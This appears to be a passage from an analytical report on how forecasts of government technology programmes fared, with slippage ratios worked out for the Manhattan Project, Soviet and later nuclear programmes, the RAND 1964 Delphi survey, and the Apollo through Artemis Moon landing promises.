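| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | Exists by the date, with partial credit | 76% |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Probabilities for five to 25 years ahead | Closeness of probabilities to outcomes | No single hit rate |

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. In 1964 the RAND survey forecast that ion engines, which push a spacecraft by expelling electrically charged particles, would become available in 1984. The Soviet Union began using electric thrusters of this kind on satellites in 1972. Mullins's rule allowed a 20-year forecast a margin of six years either side, in this case from 1978 to 1990, so the forecast counted as a miss because the engines arrived 12 years early. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by the target date, so under their rule the same forecast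 would have been entirely right.

A forecast can also be a hit under the 30% rule but a miss under Kott and Perconti's. The survey's respondents expected scientists to have created a primitive form of artificial life by 2000, and Mullins dated the first synthetic cell to 2010. The 30% rule allowed almost 11 years of delay on this 36-year forecast, but Kott and Perconti's rule would have judged it in 2000, when nothing of the kind existed.

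Which rule is better depends on what the forecast is for. If a forecast gives a date 12 years too late for a new weapon, the weapon will exist by that date, but the forecast will badly serve someone deciding when to prepare for it. The error may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a technology is possible at all.

The difficulty of the predictions varies as well. NASA's 1976 report forecast that the American space programme would return more data between 1975 and 2000 than it had in 1974. This was almost certain to happen, and it counted as a hit. The report also forecast that the largest spacecraft antennas for a certain high frequency would be 180 metres across in 2000, but the largest was about nine metres. A forecaster can raise their hit rate by making more easy predictions.

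Few of the studies have a benchmark that would correct for this. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were, so one can't tell how impressive 45% is. Kott and Perconti cite a smaller study of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981. Nine were that something would happen, and nine that it would not. Thirteen of the 18 (72%) were right 30 years later, four more than coin tosses would have got right on average.

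### Space forecasts that needed a government

Many of the boldest forecasts in RAND's 1964 survey, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), depended on state funding. The survey used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 took part, in six panels over four rounds. About half worked for RAND or advised it. For most developments, each expert named the year by which they thought the development had a 50% chance of happening, and the study reported the median.

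The table shows how eight of the survey's space predictions had turned out by December 2026. The forecast year for the satellite system is the panel's median estimate. For the other seven, it is the year of the study's summary picture of the future in which they appear.

| Prediction | Year | What happened | Within 30% of the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969 | Yes |
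| Ion engines becoming available | 1984 | In use from 1972 | No, early |
| Nuclear rocket engines becoming available | 1984 | Tested on the ground, cancelled in 1973 | No |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | Not built | No |
| Crewed flight past Venus | 1984 | Not attempted | No |
| Crewed landing on Mars | 2000 | Not attempted | No |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 2000 | Not done | No |
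| Permanent uncrewed research stations on Mars | 2000 | Temporary landers and rovers only | No |

The failures are clear except for the last row, which depends on what counts as a research station. Mullins scored that forecast as unfulfilled because every Mars mission had a limited design life. But NASA has had at least one working rover on Mars for most of the time since 2004, and a more lenient judge could call that a research station that arrived four years late.

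The eight are not a random sample, and even if the panels had judged their chances perfectly, about half the events would have come after their median dates. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels, including the one on space, when they would be 90% confident. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, so an event with a 50% date 20 years after 1964 would have a 90% date of about 2000. The nuclear rocket, the Moon base and the Venus flight have all missed that later date by more than 25 years. For a Mars landing, with a 50% date 36 years away, the same ratio gives about 2029.

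The space panel relied partly on the sponsors' own plans. Its members agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. In 1964 the American government was spending heavily to reach the Moon by the end of the decade, which it did in 1969. The later forecasts assumed that governments would keep paying for larger projects after the Moon landing, but NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966 and then fell quickly.

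An expert can judge the engineering correctly and still get the date wrong if a government cancels the programme for political reasons, as the United States did with the nuclear rocket. American engineers had built and repeatedly fired nuclear rocket engines in the Nevada desert by the end of the 1960s. The government cancelled the work in 1973, when it no longer planned the Mars missions that the engines were for.

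Gordon and Helmer asked a panel of experts when each of a set of future weapons would arrive if development went on as usual, and when it would arrive if a government began a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the experts expected a crash programme to cut the remaining time at least in half. In the last round they had to give a single date for each weapon, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would start. Their answers became about 30% less precise, as measured by the spread between experts, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to uncertainty about whether there would be a crash programme.

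Agreement among experts did not guarantee accuracy either. As the questions were repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. For one question, experts estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Between the last two rounds, the median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. No such machine existed in 2000, so the final range was entirely too early, while the previous one had allowed for another 25 years.

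### A thousand reactors by 2000

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made forecasts that were wrong even though the technology worked. In *Civilian Nuclear Power*, a 1962 report to President Kennedy, it expected nuclear plants to generate about half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. By the early 1970s it was projecting about 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had 104 licensed reactors, which produced about a fifth of its electricity.

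The commission misjudged how many plants anyone would want to build. The reactors that were built did run better after the forecast than before it. By 2000 American plants were producing nearly 90% of the electricity they would have generated at full power all year, up from less than 60% in 1980.

Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles demand every ten years. At that rate, demand would have grown about sixfold from 1973 to 2000 (1.07²⁷). Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and demand only about doubled by 2000, so the utilities needed far fewer new power stations of any kind.

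Nuclear plants also became less attractive compared with the alternatives. Construction took longer and cost more, partly because safety requirements changed while plants were being built, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which increased public opposition and led to further requirements. They eventually cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

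The forecast of 1,000 reactors depended on several hundred separate investment decisions over 27 years, which the commission did not control. It could pay for research and license designs, but most of the companies that bought reactors were private and answered to their customers, lenders and state regulators. The forecast also extended a measured trend, the method that did best in Mullins's study, but the trend did not continue.

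The thousandth reactor and the 1984 Moon base have no slippage ratio because nobody built them. In both cases, the forecasters assumed that political or commercial support would continue and estimated only how fast the engineering could progress.

### How outsiders' errors differ from sponsors'

Programmes mostly arrive later than their sponsors schedule, so lengthening sponsors' schedules usually makes them more accurate. The same correction would have made many outside forecasts worse. Multiplying the lead time of the ion-engine forecast by 1.5 would have moved the predicted date from 1984 to 1994, but the engines had been flying since 1972.

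An outside estimate needs a wider range on both sides of its date and a separate chance that the project never succeeds. That chance depends on who has to keep paying. It was small for business computers, which many companies wanted and could buy for themselves, and large for a base on the Moon, which only one or two governments could afford. Outsiders also lose their independence when they adopt a programme's official timetable, as the RAND space panel partly did. Their forecasts then tend to be too early, like the sponsor's, and averaging the two dates counts the same optimism twice.

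## Atomic weapons: the American schedule and forecasts of other countries' bombs

Some forecasters of a government AGI project model it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs and tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Its advisers and leaders put expected delivery dates in writing from 1941 onward. American officials also estimated when other countries would have bombs, so the record on atomic weapons includes both sponsors' schedules and outside estimates.

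### The project's own dates

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which engineers have to make in a nuclear reactor.

In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists, concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and that material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The date came from the chemical company ICI and assumed no major unforeseen difficulties. American scientists were more cautious. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton had written in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. In November a National Academy of Sciences committee (1941), also under Compton, expected bombs in significant quantity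 within three or four years if the United States made every possible effort.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, then sent President Roosevelt a series of reports. In March 1942 Bush expected the project to finish in 1944, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the work. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* describes a May meeting where the heads of the research programmes predicted six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by that January. In June, Bush and his colleague James Conant predicted a bomb by early 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data.

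In December 1942 Bush replaced the single date with rough odds for three dates. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) gave an extremely small chance of producing one bomb per month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by mid-1945.

The table compares each forecast with the July 1945 test. It counts "in 1944" as the end of that year and "early 1944" as 1 March.

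| Forecast | Predicted date | Years predicted | Years taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | End of 1943 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| National Academy, November 1941 | Three or four years | 3–4 | 3.7 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Bush, March 1942 | In 1944 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Programme heads, May 1942 | July 1944 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Bush and Conant, June 1942 | Early 1944 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
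| Bush, December 1942 | Middle of 1945 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The MAUD forecast was about 18 months too early, nearly all because of the time it took to decide on construction. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, 17 months after the British report, and the test followed two and a half years later, the interval the committee had allowed. The committee's estimate was a little less accurate than this match suggests, because American laboratories did a great deal of research during those 17 months.

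The score also depends on which country's bomb counts, because the MAUD Committee left open where to build the plant. Britain had no large production programme during the war and tested its first bomb in October 1952. Against that date, the same forecast has a ratio of 4.5.

The forecasts from the spring of 1942 were less accurate than the November 1941 forecast, and by December 1942 the expected date had slipped by about a year. In June, scientists had thought that a bomb needed 5–10 kg of material. By December they thought that nothing below about 15 kg would explode and that an efficient bomb needed 25 kg, which meant larger plants. They had also hoped to cut four production methods to one or two, but had dropped only one.

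A committee of industrial engineers had reviewed the whole project in November 1942, and the schedule changed little after that. Measured against the December schedule, the project had almost no delay, but this baseline leaves out earlier slippage, much as NASA's official figures leave out any slippage before a design review. The December report's summary also gave a more hopeful best estimate for the start of production, late 1944 or early 1945. The ratio against January 1945 is 1.3.

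General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge in September 1942, later promised the Army's chief of staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. His deputy told reporters after Hiroshima that the project had fixed the date of the first attack more than a year earlier, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Race Against Time*. The uranium bomb kept to this schedule, and an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

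The plutonium bomb was a few months late. Groves (1945) wrote in April, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having a plutonium bomb in late spring, and he moved the test to early July. The test took place in the middle of that month.

The cost forecast was much less accurate than the schedule. In December 1942 Bush estimated a total cost of $400 million, but the project spent about $2 billion (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Most programmes can't spend five times their budget to meet a deadline.

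### Why the delay was small

The project paid for several methods of making fissile material at once. In May 1942 Conant counted five that seemed about equally likely to work, three for uranium-235 and two for plutonium. Taking all five to full production would cost about $500 million, but Conant feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay. Hershberg writes that Conant backed several methods less out of enthusiasm than out of despair that the scientists couldn't agree on one.

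By December the project was committed to three methods of making bomb material. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, electromagnetic separation bent beams of uranium atoms with magnets, and reactors made plutonium. Groves recalled that the planners expected at least one method to fail. None did, but all ran into great difficulties, and none worked well enough for the project to safely drop the others. The engineers eventually fed partly enriched uranium from the diffusion plants into the electromagnetic plant.

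Pursuing several routes at once raises the chance that at least one delivers on time. If three routes each have a 50% chance of doing so, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. The real gain is smaller because the routes share some risks, such as a shortage of skilled workers.

The project needed a second bomb design as well. The simpler design, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, could not work with plutonium, which gives off stray neutrons that would start the reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The project would have had no bomb in 1945 if it had relied on plutonium and the gun, while uranium and the gun alone would have given it one in August and, by Groves's April estimate,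 a second before the end of the year.

The schedule also depended on wartime priority. Bush wrote in December 1942 that without the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production would begin, and that the delays might make the project not worth continuing during the war. The early money came from funds that Roosevelt and the Army controlled, so Bush didn't have to defend the project before Congress. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people.

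The managers used this priority to overlap phases that engineers normally complete one after another. They started designing a diffusion plant with 4,600 stages without waiting for results from a ten-stage trial plant. Groves's draft plan for Roosevelt skipped the pilot phase for the plutonium reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. Overlapping saves time if the early designs are roughly right, but otherwise it can mean rebuilding a very expensive factory.

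The physics was also largely settled before Roosevelt approved the big plants. By December 1942, physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, and a team in Chicago had just run the first controlled chain reaction. The remaining work was mostly industrial. About 80% of the money went to the sites that made bomb material and 4% to Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein. Extra money and workers can speed up construction more reliably than discovery.

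### Two years with little sign of a launch

A forecaster looking at the first two years of American work would probably have expected a bomb programme to launch much later than it did, or not at all. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt about uranium in August 1939. Roosevelt took more than two months to see the adviser carrying it, and then set up a small committee. In the summer of 1940 researchers still didn't know whether a chain reaction was possible at all. Wellerstein calls the period "not-terribly-productive".

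Even the scientists who wanted a larger effort doubted that it would last. In May 1941 Compton recommended six months of intensive work, but warned that the results might not justify continuing a vigorous effort when the military needed physicists for other things.

Two events then changed the government's plans within six months. In July 1941, just after an Academy report that disappointed him, Bush received a draft of the MAUD report. In October he used its findings to persuade Roosevelt to speed up the research, but not yet to start production. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the project, which had previously had little money and no deadlines, had plenty of money but too little time.

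A launch rate estimated from 1939 to 1941 would not have predicted this, because nothing like either event happened in those two years. A forecaster could have done better by asking what might change Roosevelt's mind, such as American entry into the war or evidence that a bomb was easier to build than expected.

The launch also has no single date. The Department of Energy concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project." Roosevelt authorised faster research in October 1941 and approved a plan for production in June 1942. In August the Army set up the Manhattan District, which gave the project its name, and in December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. A forecast of a launch by the end of 1941 would be right if the October 1941 authorisation counts as the launch, but wrong if any of the later steps does. The bomb took 5.7 years counting from the first uranium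 committee in October 1939, or 2.5 years counting from the December 1942 approval.

Most people also could not have checked such a forecast, because the project was secret until the United States used the bomb in August 1945.

### Overestimating Germany

The Americans were also trying to estimate the progress of a secret programme, Germany's. In December 1942 Bush thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but he admitted that such comparisons were close to pure speculation. The evidence included Germany's early start in 1939 and its interest in Norwegian heavy water, which was useful for some kinds of reactor. Conant had reasoned that spring that if the Germans were hard at work, they couldn't be far behind, since they had begun with the same facts.

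The reasoning was sound, but the Germans only explored the idea of a bomb and never committed the people and resources for a production programme. American officials had estimated how quickly Germany could build a bomb if it tried, and gave too little weight to the chance that it wouldn't try.

### Underestimating the Soviet Union

After the war American officials made the opposite mistake, although an earlier forecast by Bush and Conant had been close to right. In September 1944 they advised the Secretary of War that any nation with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position of that time in three or four years. The United States took almost ten more months to test a bomb. If the Soviet Union needed the same time for that last stage, the forecast implied that it could test one between mid-1948 and mid-1949. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

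Groves, who knew more about building a bomb than almost anyone, expected the Soviets to take much longer. The historian Michael Gordin notes in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves gave three different ranges within three months in 1945, one of them about ten years. Groves also told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

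American intelligence estimates fell between these extremes at first, but got worse. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from 1946. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date.

| Forecast | Predicted date of the Soviet bomb | Slippage ratio |
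|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | About ten years away | 0.4 |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 0.4–0.9 |
| CIA, December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953 | 0.3 |
| Groves, June 1948 | 1955 at the earliest | 0.2 or less |
| CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | 0.2 |
| CIA, 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost 0 |

The last estimate came out five days before the test. All the ratios are below 1, so adding the usual project delay would have made these forecasts worse. Houghton writes that the Soviets needed half the time American intelligence had predicted. That is true counting from 1945, since they took four years instead of the predicted eight. Counting from July 1948, they took less than a quarter of the predicted time.

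The July 1948 estimate was wrong even though the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence services of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force all endorsed it. Marginal Revolution credits the Air Force as the only institution to get the date right. Some Air Force officers may have expected a bomb sooner, but their intelligence service endorsed the 1953 date.

### Uranium, spies and the wrong bottleneck

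Uranium supply was the main reason for the late dates. The United States had access to ore that was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. Britain and America had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium of its own, and the CIA's analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, trusted the surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but the analysts had no direct evidence of them.

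The analysts did have strong indirect evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American output was 3–5 tons a year. Calcium this pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the only plausible use for so much of it was nuclear. Each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a known uranium works.

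In June 1947 the analysts agreed that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore to run them. They judged that the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

The calculation behind that date was better than the final estimate. The Americans took about 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. The Soviets had started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, but it was a good guide to the time between first reactor and first test. The analysts counted from a date about five months too late, and then treated the nearly correct result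 as a limit that the Soviets probably wouldn't approach because of their uranium.

By July 1948 the CIA had learned that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955 but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. The office responsible wrote about 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

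Espionage gave the Soviets a head start that the estimates largely discounted. Groves had known during the war that Soviet agents were seeking the project's secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed them the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviets could also draw on captured German specialists, the American government's published account of the project, and the knowledge that a bomb would work. CIA analysts judged that the shortage of good ore cancelled out the help from spies and German scientists.

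It is hard to say how many years espionage saved the Soviets. They matched the American pace despite worse ore and a war-damaged economy, so the stolen design and the other help may have made up for those handicaps. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years, which assumed good scientific resources but no espionage, suggests the Soviets might have succeeded fairly soon without spies.

Groves made a different error. According to War on the Rocks, he relied on the executives whose companies had built the American plants. One estimated that the Soviets would need five years to develop the porous barrier for gaseous diffusion and at least ten to build the plant. In 1948 Groves wrote that even if the United States had sent the Soviets complete blueprints when the war ended in 1945, they would have needed at least a decade. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it didn't require a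 working diffusion plant. Outsiders can miss a programme if they concentrate on the hardest part of a route it isn't taking.

### Kennedy's warning

By March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy told a press conference that month that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" in preventing the spread.

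China had joined the original four nuclear powers by 1970, and Israel probably had too, though it has never confirmed this. India tested a device in 1974. At most three countries had therefore joined by 1975, making seven in total, whereas Kennedy had feared that 11 to 16 would join. Sixty years after his warning, nine countries had nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and he made it while seeking a treaty to limit nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty five months later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. If these treaties discouraged other countries from building bombs, his warning was partly a forecast of what would happen without them. No one can check that part, because no one knows how many countries would otherwise have built bombs.

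Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a Brookings Institution review of forecasts since the start of the nuclear age, found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Yusuf attributed this partly to alarmism and partly to the many incentives countries had not to build the weapons. Sweden, for example, worked on a bomb and gave up, and West Germany and Japan could have built one but did not.

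A count of the countries able to build a bomb is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of how many will decide to build one. If 16 countries can build a bomb and each has a 20% chance of choosing to, the expected number of new nuclear states is about three, even if every programme succeeds. As with wartime Germany, the forecasters knew more about what countries could do than about what their leaders would decide.

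### China, India, Iraq and Iran

Estimates for China were fairly accurate. In December 1960 American intelligence thought China would most likely test its first bomb in 1963, but that 1964 was possible if Soviet help was limited. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers shortly before this estimate, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. If we take mid-1963 as the predicted date, the slippage ratio is about 1.5.

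The agencies did worse when the test was imminent. In August 1964 they could see from satellite photographs that a test site would be ready in about two months, but they judged that China wouldn't use it before the end of the year. They thought China would make its first bomb from plutonium and that it didn't yet have enough, but China used enriched uranium. Groves had made the reverse mistake about the Soviets, worrying about uranium separation when the Soviets were making plutonium.

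India could have tested a device years before it did, so the uncertainty was mostly about politics. An American estimate of August 1972 gave roughly even odds that India would test within the next several years and describe the explosion as peaceful. India did so in May 1974. Even odds were reasonable, but American intelligence agencies gave no warning of that test or of India's next tests, in 1998.

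American agencies erred in both directions on Iraq. They underestimated its programme before the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors found a large secret effort that included electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project method that most experts considered obsolete. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The 2002 estimate therefore has no slippage ratio, because there was no longer a programme to finish.

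Forecasts of an Iranian bomb have repeatedly been too early. *The New York Times* reported in January 1995 that American and Israeli officials feared Iran could have a bomb in about five years. Iran still had no known nuclear weapon 30 years later, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Counting only to that attack, the slippage ratio would already be about 6. But the officials were describing what Iran could do, not what it would choose to do, and American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Outsiders can't tell from the absence of a bomb alone how much of the error was about Iran's abilities and how much was about its choices.

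In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found that American agencies overestimated the progress of some countries' nuclear programmes and underestimated that of others. The cases above fit that finding. No single multiplier would have corrected both the 1948 estimates of the Soviet programme and the 1995 estimates of Iran's.

### Why later programmes took longer

The speed of the first nuclear programmes was a poor guide to the speed of later ones. The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared the two groups in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and a related article in *Foreign Affairs*.

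| Start of dedicated weapons programme | Countries | Built a bomb by 2012 | Average time for those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| After 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Of the seven later programmes without a bomb, Hymans counted six as failures and left Iran's undecided. A forecaster in 1970 using the earlier programmes as the reference class would have expected every new one to succeed in about seven years. The three later successes took 2.4 times as long on average, and that average excludes the failures.

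Later programmes could draw on much more public science and knew that bombs worked, but Hymans argues that their main problem was management. In his account, the successful early programmes gave scientists and engineers considerable independence and rewarded professional standards. Many later programmes belonged to states with weak institutions, whose leaders interfered in technical work, demanded quick results and drove away good staff, and buying equipment abroad couldn't fix these problems.

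The timing makes that explanation hard to separate from others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide the cases, and suppliers tightened their export controls over the next decade. Some later programmes faced sabotage or military attack, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Most of the countries best able to build a bomb had already done so or decided against it, so the later starters included weaker states.

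The explanations lead to different forecasts for a new programme. If management matters most, a rich state with strong scientific institutions could still finish about as quickly as the early programmes did. If foreign obstruction matters most, even a well-run programme could take far longer when it depends on equipment its rivals control.

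## Crewed Moon landings, from Apollo to Artemis

As with nuclear weapons, the first Moon programme was the fastest. American leaders have promised a crewed landing four times, in 1961, 1989, 2004 and 2019. These promises come close to a repeated experiment, because NASA was supposed to do roughly the same thing each time. Only the first has led to a landing so far. In the table, a deadline given as a year counts as the end of that year.

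| Promise | Landing due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (May 1961) | 1969 | Landed in July 1969 | 0.95 |
| Space Exploration Initiative (1989) | 2001, in NASA's fastest plan | Congress refused the money | None |
| Vision for Space Exploration (2004) | 2020 | Government cancelled it in 2010 | None |
| Artemis (2019) | 2024 | No landing yet, now due in 2028 | 1.3 so far, 1.7 if NASA lands at the end of 2028 |

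The two cancelled programmes count as misses, although they have no ratio. But the broader 2004 prediction, that Americans would be back on the Moon by 2020, will have a ratio of 1.5 if NASA lands a crew at the end of 2028.

### Apollo

NASA's long-range plan of December 1959 put a crewed Moon landing after 1970. A year later, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers thought a landing might be possible around 1975. In March 1961 President Kennedy approved more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft.

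Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed the following week. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson to find a space programme that the United States could win. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing "before this decade is out". The advisers' forecast of 1975 has a ratio of about 0.6, largely because they had not assumed a crash programme.

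Kennedy's deadline was based partly on engineering assessments. In February 1961 a NASA committee had reported that a landing was feasible between 1968 and 1970, and Johnson's review suggested that 1966 or 1967 was conceivable. A draft of Kennedy's speech named 1967, but NASA's leaders wanted a margin and persuaded the White House to promise a landing by the end of the decade instead.

In November 1962 NASA was still aiming for a landing in late 1967, so Apollo landed about a year and a half after its internal target. Measured from May 1961 against a target of the end of 1967, the slippage ratio is 1.2. Apollo met its public deadline because that deadline was two years later than the internal target.

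In September 1963 two NASA engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, told George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, that NASA had about a one-in-ten chance of meeting even the public deadline for a landing. They thought late 1971 was more likely. Mueller responded by planning to fly the whole Saturn V rocket on its first launch instead of testing it one stage at a time. That launch succeeded in November 1967, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

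A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA did not fly a crew in an Apollo capsule until October 1968. Starting with that flight, it completed four crewed test missions and the first Moon landing within about nine months.

Apollo could move this quickly because NASA's annual budget grew from less than $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1964. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. Apollo cost about $25 billion, compared with an early public estimate of $20 billion.

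Political support was weakening before the landing. In 1963 Congress cut NASA's request from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion, and Kennedy suggested a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. After his assassination that November, the deadline became a memorial to him, and Johnson protected it. If the landing had taken several more years, NASA would have had to finish on a shrinking budget.

Urgency didn't guarantee success either. The Soviet Union approved its own landing programme in August 1964, hoping to land in 1967 or 1968. It started three years after the Americans, spent less and divided the work between rival design bureaus. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government stopped the work in 1974.

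### The promises of 1989 and 2004

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the Apollo landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon to stay and then going on to Mars, a proposal that became the Space Exploration Initiative. Bush gave no date for the Moon, but the fastest plans in NASA's subsequent 90-day study put a crew there in 2001. The study's cost estimates came to about $500 billion over three decades, when NASA's whole budget was about $12 billion a year.

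Bush asked for about $300 million for the first year of work, and Congress refused almost all of it. In May 1990 he set a deadline of 2019 for a landing on Mars, but Congress still didn't provide the money. The Cold War was ending and Congress was worried about the deficit. The Clinton administration later dropped the initiative, before engineering work had got far enough to fall behind schedule.

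President George W. Bush made the next promise in January 2004, a year after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His Vision for Space Exploration called for a new crew capsule to carry astronauts by 2014 and for a return to the Moon by 2020. He asked for only $1 billion of new money over five years and planned to move another $11 billion from NASA's other programmes. NASA named the resulting programme Constellation and at first aimed to land in 2018.

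Constellation's later budgets were smaller than its planners had assumed. In 2009 a review committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, concluded that NASA could not afford a lander and its surface equipment until "well into the 2030s, if ever". The committee estimated that a worthwhile exploration programme needed about $3 billion more a year. In February 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it.

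Congress accepted the cancellation but kept the Orion capsule. It also ordered NASA to build a large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), using shuttle technology and many of the same contractors. Both Orion and the SLS took about twice as long as predicted. The Vision had promised a crewed flight within 11 years, but Orion first carried a crew after 22, in April 2026. The 2010 law set a goal of having the SLS ready by the end of 2016, but the rocket first flew in November 2022.

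### Artemis and its five landing dates

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years. This moved the agency's target from 2028 to 2024, within what would have been President Trump's second consecutive term. NASA soon named the programme Artemis.

Funding again fell short of what the target date required. For fiscal year 2021, the White House requested about $3.4 billion for lunar landers, and Congress provided $850 million. When NASA abandoned its 2024 landing target in November 2021, its administrator blamed inadequate funding, a lawsuit over the lander contract and a target that had never been technically realistic.

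| Date set | Landing due | Years ahead | Slippage ratio if NASA lands at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2024 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| November 2021 | 2025 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| February 2026 | 2028 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Over the seven years covered by the table, the time remaining until the planned landing fell by only three years. After four revisions, NASA is again aiming for the year it had planned on before Pence's speech.

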